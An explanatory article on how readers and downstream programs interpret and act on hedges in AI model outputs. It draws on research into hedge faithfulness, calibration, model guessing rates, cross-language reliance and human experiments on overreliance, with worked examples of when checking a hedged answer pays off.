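# How people and programs act on hedges in AI outputs

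## What a hedge is and when it is worth acting on

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". People hedge often. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* cites a count of one hedge every fifteen seconds in some conversations. Language models hedge too. These are AI systems that generate text, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding agents. Their answers go to people, including patients, doctors and programmers, and to downstream programs. A downstream program is software, often another language model, that takes a model's output as its input.

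A hedge has a practical effect only if it changes what its reader does. Someone who sees "probably" might look the answer up, ask a colleague, or give the claim less weight in a decision. They might also do what they would have done without the hedge. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often hedged answers are wrong and how much time or money it takes to check them.

### Hedges and things that resemble them

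*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) separates an assertion's content, the proposition it presents, from its force, the way the speaker takes responsibility for that proposition. Adding "I think" to "Jane left the party" weakens the force without changing the content. Some hedges report a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect", "if I'm not mistaken"). Others point to a kind of evidence that people usually regard as unreliable ("apparently", "reportedly", "perhaps"). With either kind, the speaker can then admit ignorance without sounding odd, as in "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know." Without the "perhaps", the same admission sounds contradictory. Benton and van Elswyk take this as evidence that speakers present themselves as knowing what they state plainly, but not what they hedge.

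The same word can be a hedge in one place and ordinary content in another. "Jane probably left the party" is a hedged answer to "Who left the party?" but an unhedged claim about a probability when it answers "Who probably left the party?" This makes hedges hard to count automatically. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a word list that includes "seem", "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and discards a match if any of the three words before it is a negation. Anyone can repeat such a count, but matching words does not show which question a sentence was answering.

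Van Elswyk argues that without hedges, a speaker who only half-knows something would have to either keep silent or mislead. A hedge lets the speaker share the information while warning the hearer that believing it is risky. On this account, "Don't hold me to this, but" is not a hedge, because the speaker uses it to avoid blame and it doesn't weaken the claim.

Several other features of AI answers look like hedges and work differently. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a museum closes on Sundays.

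| Form | The answer |
|---|---|
| Plain claim | The museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but I think the museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays. |
| Disclaimer | The museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays. AI can make mistakes. |
| Confidence score | The museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays (60% likely to be right). |
| Abstention | I can't tell you when the museum closes on Sundays. |
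| Politeness | You might want to arrive well before 5 p.m., when the museum closes on Sundays. |

A disclaimer is a warning attached to all answers or to a whole class of them. It may well be true, but it accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help a reader choose which answer to check. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Abstention means declining to answer instead of answering with a hedge, so the user gets no closing time, right or wrong. In the polite version, "might" softens a piece of advice but doesn't hedge the closing time.

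Readers confuse politeness with doubt, which can reverse a hedge's effect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 adults in France to imagine a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia, or "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions are about equally common in France. For insomnia, 17.4% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful and the rest thought the doctor was unsure. For deafness, 60% chose tact. Participants who chose tact for deafness gave it a best-fitting probability of 74% on average, compared with 55% among those who chose doubt. The 295 participants who chose doubt in both cases gave nearly identical figures for the two conditions. *A Direct and Comprehensive Test of Two Postulates of Politeness Theory* cites later experiments in which listeners who assumed politeness or caution adjusted both numerical and verbal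 statements upwards.

Those speakers were human; when an AI system hedges, people seem to take the hedge mostly at face value, though not always. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 186 people who had used a fictional medical search engine why it expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the particular question, for example because it found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were meant to make it seem more human or to avoid responsibility for a wrong answer. A reader who thinks a hedge is there to avoid responsibility has little reason to treat the hedged answer more carefully than an unhedged one.

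### From the model's uncertainty to the reader's action

Suppose a second program turns the chatbot's museum answer into a day plan for a traveller. The hedge helps the traveller only if six things happen: the model's uncertainty reflects how likely it is to be wrong, its wording conveys that uncertainty, the second program keeps the hedge in the plan, and the traveller notices it, interprets it correctly and acts on it.

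A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers estimate that uncertainty from, among other things, the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or the agreement among its answers when they ask it the same question many times. Hedges are informative if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Even perfectly faithful hedges can be uninformative, because a model's internal uncertainty may have little to do with its actual mistakes.

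A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Stated confidence can still be useful when it is badly calibrated. If a model states 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time, and 85% on answers that are right half the time, both figures are too high, but the lower one still marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

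A handoff is when one person, model or program passes its output to the next. Here the planning program might copy the hedge into the day plan, or it might write only "museum closes 5 p.m." Hedge loss means dropping a hedge at a handoff while keeping the claim it qualified.

If the hedge reaches the traveller, they still have to notice it and understand it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, argue that seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it. They had twelve daily users of language models read long generated texts and mark whatever seemed doubtful. Participants had trouble deciding whether a passage was uncertain and how much of the surrounding text the doubt covered. In a bilingual experiment, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied more on answers containing expressions of certainty or doubt when they read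 them in Japanese than in English. Models also hedged more in Japanese, but this did not offset readers' tendency to discount the hedges.

The last link is action. The traveller might choose verification, which means checking the answer against another source, such as the museum's website, before acting on it. In other settings the right response is escalation, which means passing the decision to a person or a higher authority. An automated agent about to delete files based on "this is probably the old copy" could stop and ask its user.

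A hedge can fail in four ways. The traveller may skim to "5 p.m." and not read it. They may read it, understand it and ignore it. The planning program may have removed it before the traveller saw anything. Or the traveller may give it too much weight and drop the museum from the plan, although the answer had a fair chance of being right. In the first three cases, the traveller acts on the claim as if it had no hedge, but each case calls for a different fix. Better layout might help with an unread hedge but not with a removed one. An ignored hedge may not need fixing, as some simple arithmetic shows.

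### What a hedge is worth

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. It hedges a quarter of its answers, and 50% of those are right, compared with 90% of the rest. Acting on a wrong answer loses 10 units of value. Checking an answer uses 3 units and finds any error.

On average, 100 answers then include 25 hedged ones, of which 12.5 are wrong, and 75 plain ones, of which 7.5 are wrong. A reader who never checks accepts all 20 errors, for a total loss of 200, or 2.0 per answer. A reader who always checks has a loss of 300, or 3.0 per answer, which is worse than never checking. A reader who checks only the hedged answers loses 75 on the checks and another 75 on the 7.5 errors among the plain answers, for a total of 150, or 1.5 per answer.

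Now suppose the hedge is uninformative. The model still hedges a quarter of its answers, but hedged and plain answers are both right 80% of the time. Checking the 25 hedged answers still costs 75, but 15 errors remain among the 75 plain answers, and they cost 150. The total is 225, or 2.25 per answer, so the reader would have done better to ignore the hedges, at a cost of 2.0 per answer.

| Policy | Cost per answer, informative hedge | Cost per answer, uninformative hedge |
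|---|---|---|
| Never check | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always check | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Check only hedged answers | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the check. With the costs in the table, that means the chance of an error must be above 30%. The informative hedge sorts the answers into a group with a 50% chance of error, which is worth checking, and a group with a 10% chance, which is not. The uninformative hedge leaves both groups at 20%, so neither is worth checking.

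A reader who has learned that a model's hedges are uninformative is right to ignore them, and saves 0.25 per answer by doing so. But removing an informative hedge leaves the reader to choose between checking every answer and checking none. The better of those options loses 2.0 per answer, which is 0.5 more than the reader would lose by acting on the hedge.

That cost depends on the reader's situation as well as on the model. If a check costs less than 1, the reader should check every answer, hedged or not. If it costs more than 5, the reader should check nothing, even though half the hedged answers are wrong. The informative hedge changes the best policy only between those two figures. It is worth most, 0.75 per answer, when a check costs 2, because a reader without hedges would then do equally well by checking everything or nothing. The cost of an error matters too. With the check back at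 3, the hedge makes a difference when an error costs between 6 and 30. A pharmacist can therefore have good reason to check an answer marked "probably" when somebody settling a bet does not.

The assumption that a check finds every error is generous, but checking the hedged answers in the original example is still worthwhile as long as a check catches more than 60% of errors. The calculation can also include overweighting. A reader who discards all 25 hedged answers without checking them avoids 12.5 wrong answers but loses 12.5 right ones. That is the best policy only if going without an answer is less of a burden than a check, which is set at 3 units.

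### Reliance and the adviser experiment

Reliance means using an AI answer in one's own decision, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Overreliance is accepting answers that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting answers that are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, connect both to a 1997 typology of how people misuse and disuse automation. Their example of overreliance is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. A hedge that makes readers reject right and wrong answers equally often reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

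Most of the evidence on how people respond to hedges comes from the adviser experiment, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge and the AI as adviser. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence in it. They then see an AI prediction with an explanation, predict again and give a new confidence rating. Comparing the two predictions shows whether the advice changed anyone's answer.

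*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when participants give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. A participant who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). One who starts out wrong and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). If the participant and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the advice or simply held the same view.

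Other researchers look only at the final answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores whether participants followed or overrode the AI, separately for right and wrong advice. If someone reaches a wrong answer alone and then finds that the AI agrees, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts that as following wrong advice, whereas *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* would leave the trial out. Overreliance rates from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable, even where the papers use the same term.

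Kim and colleagues also did not ask participants for a first answer, because they chose medical questions they did not expect lay people to be able to answer unaided. They split 404 participants in the United States into four groups. One group saw plain answers from the fictional search engine. A second saw first-person hedges on half the answers ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and a third saw impersonal hedges on half ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. The researchers recorded agreement with the AI, correctness, time and clicks on the linked sources, and asked participants what they had based each answer on.

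Agreement with an AI system overstates reliance on it, because people often reach the same answer on their own. Participants who saw the system's plain answers agreed with it on 80.9% of questions, but those who worked without AI also gave the same answer as the system on 58.4%. Only the difference of 22.5 percentage points can count as the system's influence.

In this experiment, the AI was right on exactly four of the eight questions, and Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so every answer, hedged or plain, had an even chance of being wrong. This isolated the effect of the words well, since the answers differed in nothing else. But a participant who used the hedges to decide which answers to check would have been choosing at random, and the experiment cannot show how people fare over time with hedges that track a model's real errors.

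This literature also covers a narrow range of participants and tasks. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. The scoring requires answers that are plainly right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models often produce long text that is partly correct or a matter of opinion. A doctor editing a drafted letter can keep one sentence, soften another and delete a third, and a single score for agreement would not capture these separate decisions.

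## What AI hedges mean, to the model and to the reader

Kim and colleagues chose at random which medical answers to hedge, whereas in ordinary use the model produces its own hedges. A reader can then learn something from "probably" if the model tends to write it when it is unsure and the reader takes it to mean roughly that degree of doubt. Either condition can fail without the other. A model might use "probably" at random, or use it consistently for a level of confidence that no reader would guess.

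### Measuring whether hedges are faithful

To test whether a hedge is faithful, researchers need one number for the model's uncertainty and another for the strength of its wording. They often get the first by measuring how well repeated answers agree. If a chatbot says that a museum closes at 5 p.m., and 12 of 20 further answers to the same question agree, its confidence in that claim is 0.6. This method works even on models whose internal probabilities are private, but it measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times gets a confidence of 1.

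Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used a second language model to compare each claim with 20 fresh answers. It also rated how decisive the claim sounded, from 0 to 1. These ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's own ratings, so they are a usable but noisy stand-in for how an average reader hears the words. The faithfulness of a claim is then:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

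"The museum closes at 5 p.m." has a decisiveness of 1, so if the model's confidence is 0.6, the sentence's faithfulness is 0.6. At the same confidence, "The museum probably closes at 5 p.m." has a faithfulness of 0.9 if its decisiveness is rated 0.7. To score a whole model, Liu and colleagues average faithfulness within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, so that the result doesn't depend on how many easy questions the model was asked. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness always equals its confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the bands.

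The study tested 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several from the Llama and Qwen families, on ten sets of questions. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, even when a model's repeated answers to the same question disagreed widely. Asking for hedges where appropriate raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, using the best of several prompts for each set of questions. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

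MetaFaith is a way of writing longer instructions that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, these instructions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedges. When Liu and colleagues removed the part about self-awareness and kept the examples, GPT-4o mini's score still rose by about two thirds as much.

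A higher score does not always mean better-placed hedges. A model that gave every answer the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 under this formula, because its wording would be only 0.25 away from its confidence on average. Its hedges would not help a reader decide which answers to check. Correlating decisiveness with confidence would identify such a model. Liu and colleagues calculated this correlation from each model's averages across the question sets, before applying their new instructions. For 14 of the 16 models, it was between −0.22 and 0.23.

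### Whether each hedge has a stable meaning

MetaFaith compares a model's confidence with how people interpret its words. But a model could consistently use "perhaps" for answers that it gives almost every time, and a regular user could learn what the word means when that model uses it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. For each hedge, they then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

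Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For about half the models, the confidence behind a given hedge was clearly higher on sets where the model got more answers right. The same "I think" can therefore reflect more confidence in a history answer than in a maths answer.

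The hedges also differed little from one another. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of their averages was only 8% to 29% of the mean. When "no hedge" was counted as one of the hedges, the models ranked them in a similar order from one set to the next, with a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27, although one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its order. For most of these models, the stable difference is between hedging and not hedging, so a reader has some reason to be more careful with a hedged answer but little reason to trust "probably" more than "possibly".

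Newer and larger models had smaller errors, but this may not be progress, because confidence is easy to predict when it is about the same for every hedge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 within a set and 0.12 across sets, but also one of the narrowest spreads, at 8%, and the least stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.32. MetaFaith-style instructions made the hedges still more alike, narrowing the spread from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

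One possible explanation is that models lack a working scale of probability words. To test this separately from the models' own doubt, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as chances of a flood or of cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. The estimates came from 100 distributions that varied in their most probable value and in how tightly they clustered around it. The researchers repeated every case ten times in each of six settings, at ten levels of randomness in the models' output. Their calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses stronger phrases for larger numbers and lower when it leaves phrases unused.

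GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 on likelihood. It always chose the same phrase for the same case, and its choices were on average only 0.08 away from expert definitions of the phrases. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Models kept using phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied. Giving them the summary statistics did not help, so faulty arithmetic was not the main problem.

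The scores for uncertainty are probably too harsh. Even the widest distributions in the test kept about 95% of their estimates within 14 percentage points of the average, so "completely uncertain" was a poor description of any of them. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Its result on likelihood still shows that a recent model can match a probability word to a number it has been given. Liu and Cohan did not test GPT-5.4, but if similar models can do the same, their unstable hedges must have another main cause, such as a failure to use their own uncertainty when choosing words.

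Even faithful hedges would be informative only if they fell on wrong answers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small program on human ratings to turn hedges into confidence scores, then compared the scores with the correctness of the answers. They report how often a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50%, and an abstention counts as no confidence. Without being asked to hedge, GPT-5 mini reached 76% on one set of hard factual questions but only 54% and 57% on two others. Asking it to hedge when uncertain raised these figures to 81%, 60% and 67%. On the last two sets, asking it to state its confidence as a number instead worked better, reaching 74% and 79%.

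### Guesses stated as facts

Many wrong answers carry no hedge, partly because models guess when they could abstain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, although "guessing rate" describes it better.

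According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test. At its maximum effort setting, it also guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Models that are close in ability can therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that by abstaining whenever it is in doubt, which does not lower its overall AA-Omniscience score.

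Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40. The reader gets about 24 wrong answers and 16 abstentions, so 29% of the 84 answers are wrong. If the model states them all flatly, the reader can't tell from the wording which ones are guesses. Using the earlier example's figures of 10 units lost per error and 3 per check, a 29% risk is slightly too low to justify checking, so the reader accepts every answer and loses 240 units. If the model had hedged exactly the 24 wrong answers, the reader could have checked only those and lost 72. Real hedges would be less accurately placed, but even rough ones could save part of the difference. At a guessing rate of 4%, the same model would give only one or two wrong answers, and flat wording would do little harm.

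The guessing rate does not record how many wrong answers came with a hedge, so it cannot show how often readers had some warning. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* draws on experiments in which people relied more on plain answers, with neither a hedge nor a claim of certainty, than on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain".

### What readers take probability words to mean

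Psychologists and intelligence analysts studied how readers interpret hedges long before chatbots existed. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found that colleagues had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" in a report but had very different odds in mind. Thomas Wallsten and other psychologists later found that people rank such phrases in much the same order but assign them different probabilities. Official definitions have limited effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people around the world to interpret sentences from its reports, readers tended to put the stronger phrases closer to 50% than the definitions allow.

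Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, repeated this kind of test with 94 people in the United States and ten language models. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated, in steps of five percentage points, how probable Maria thought it was. The statements could not be verified, so participants could not base their answers on their own knowledge. As a group, they gave higher numbers to stronger phrases. But on average, only 28% of responses to a phrase matched its most common number, and two people chosen at random would have given the same number only 18% of the time. A person's typical estimate for a phrase was about nine percentage points from the group's average.

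Seven of the ten models matched the group's most common readings better than individual people did. The models did worse when their training inclined them to treat a statement as true or false. Belem and colleagues also used trivia statements, half of them true and half false. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence seven points lower, on average, when the statement was false, even though the speaker had used the same words. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in June 2024 for headlines on two "probable" findings, it wrote that scientists "conclude" humans are driving climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. What the model had learned about these topics was correct, but when a model's information is wrong or out of date, the same habit would distort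 a correct report. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### What models know and what people think they know

Belem and colleagues gave their readers single phrases, but readers of a chatbot usually see a phrase inside an explanation, which may be long and fluent. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how people judge the whole answer. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, involved 301 people in the United States and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, many at university or professional level, and GPT-4o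 mini answered trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They selected questions to cover the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o mini on a larger sample of trivia.

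In the first experiment, participants saw the models' default explanations. In the second, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. For all three models, participants rated answers lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure".

People also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. Trust was highest for long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower for short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest for responses that gave only the answer and the phrase about confidence. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation can therefore cancel part of a hedge's effect.

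To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then discarded every rating in which it did not. No participant used a system that linked its phrases to the model's confidence, although UC Irvine's public summary (2025) describes them as linked from the start. The table gives the results. Discrimination is the chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is pure guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

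| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The model's own | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| | People's, default explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | People's, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Calibration error | The model's own | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| | People's, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| | People's, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |

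With the default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models contained much better information. Matched wording recovered about one to two thirds of the lost discrimination. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best result from the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 65% instead of 69%, which is still better than with the default explanations.

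Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. With matched wording, they could tell more often that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the knowledge to replace it, and the experiment gave them no way to check. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model on it.

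Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why the default explanations sounded so sure. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that a model writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best supports that answer.

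### The same hedge in another language

Hedging also varies between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* measured how models word their answers in different languages and how bilingual people respond. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with an expression of confidence in each answer. GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

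For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people who also spoke English saw trivia questions with only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strong expressions 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese readers tended to discount hedges, which may be because they expect them routinely. Translating a hedge word for word can therefore weaken its warning.

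Multiplying the error rates by the reliance rates gives an estimated chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded wrong answer. For GPT-4o, it is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. It also assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable here because they could not see the answers.

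### When a faithful "likely" misleads

Suppose a model writes "likely" only when its confidence is 60%, and those answers are right 60% of the time, but the reader takes "likely" to mean 85%. By Liu and Cohan's standard, the model is perfectly consistent. MetaFaith compares the model's confidence with how sure the wording sounds to a reader, which is the comparison that matters for the reader's decision. By that standard, the hedge scores only 0.75, because the wording sounds 25 points too sure.

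Suppose an error costs 10 units and a check costs 3. A reader who thinks the risk of error is 15% expects to lose 1.5 units by accepting the answer, so they don't check. If the real risk is 40%, accepting loses 4 units on average, one more than a check. This misreading changes the decision only when a check costs between 1.5 and 4 units. Below that range the reader would check anyway, and above it checking wouldn't be worthwhile even at the true risk. Readers can also overestimate the risk. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 65% when the model is right 95% of the time would spend 3 units on a check to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

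The faithful "likely" would still help someone who has time to check only a few answers. If the model's plain answers are right 95% of the time and the reader trusts them more than the "likely" ones, the reader will correctly check the "likely" ones first. Poor discrimination would lead the reader to check the wrong group, while poor calibration leads to too many checks or too few.

Choosing a better word would narrow the gap. On the climate panel's scale, 60% falls under "about as likely as not", and the cut-offs that Steyvers and colleagues chose for GPT-3.5 would turn it into "I am not sure". But no word will suit every reader. If people read a phrase as 60% on average, someone who reads it as 69% still sees a 31% risk of error and checks, while someone who reads it as 75% sees a 25% risk and does not. A regular user could also learn from experience that this model's "likely" answers are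 right six times in ten. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this lesson may not apply to every subject, since a hedge that goes with 60% confidence on history questions may go with a different figure on medical ones.

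## Whether hedges change what people decide

A reader who understands a hedge may still make the same decision they would have made without it, and if the decision does change, it may not improve. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If hedges lower both figures to 60%, the reader relies on the chatbot less but is no better at choosing when to rely on it. If hedges lower acceptance of wrong answers to 40% and leave acceptance of right ones at 80%, the reader is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance gap, which is the share of right answers a reader accepts minus the share of wrong ones, measures this improvement. It stays at zero in the first case and widens to 40 percentage points in the second.

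A general fall in reliance protects people whose chatbot is usually wrong. When the chatbot is usually right, it mostly costs them right answers.

### Random hedges on medical questions

Later studies of hedged AI answers often start from a medical experiment that Kim and colleagues ran in September 2023. They had collected the AI answers that July from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, and half of the answers were correct. For two of the groups, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in a random half of the answers.

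| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Acceptance gap (points) | 21.5 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 42.6 |
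| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The acceptance gap follows from the two rows above it, because on a yes-or-no question, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI. The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the rows do not average exactly.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI system by 6.1 points and raised accuracy by 8.9, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant. People without the system were the most accurate overall, since it was wrong half the time. First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by using the system, but less than half of the loss on questions it got wrong.

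With first-person hedges, the gap between participants' acceptance of correct and incorrect answers widened from 21.5 to 38.0 points, so they were better at telling the two apart. The hedges were placed at random, so participants could not have used them to identify wrong answers. The improvement must have come from their own knowledge or from other sources. An uninformative hedge can therefore improve decisions if it makes people think again and they have better information to rely on.

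The improvement extended to plain answers. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on plain ones, not a significant difference. When a plain answer was wrong, this group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Some participants seem to have become more careful with all the system's answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the experiment as showing that hedges did not improve accuracy. That is true when comparing hedged and plain answers within a group, but not when comparing the first-person group with the group that saw only plain answers.

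Kim and colleagues planned the main comparisons in advance, but their separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory and used four questions the AI answered correctly and four it answered incorrectly. They excluded 252 of 656 responses, for reasons such as failed attention checks and copied text, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users. About 90% of those who saw hedges reported noticing them.

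### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy between the group that saw first-person hedges and the group that saw impersonal ones. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group with plain answers, but this doesn't show that first-person hedges work better. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. It lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

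The wording had a clearer effect on willingness to use the system. Participants who saw first-person hedges were significantly less willing to use it than those in either of the other groups. Ratings of the system's ability and honesty barely changed. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers" and did not feel able to trust it.

Participants' explanations for the hedges suggest a reason. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed a limitation of the system, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often pointed to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). If "I'm not sure" sounds like a weakness in the adviser, it gives a reader grounds to doubt the plain answers too and perhaps to stop using the system, whereas "It's not clear" casts doubt only on the answer at hand. This would explain why the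 first-person effect spread to plain answers, but nobody has tested it directly. Few experiments could test it, because they rarely measure what the reader doubts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance and few measured scepticism itself.

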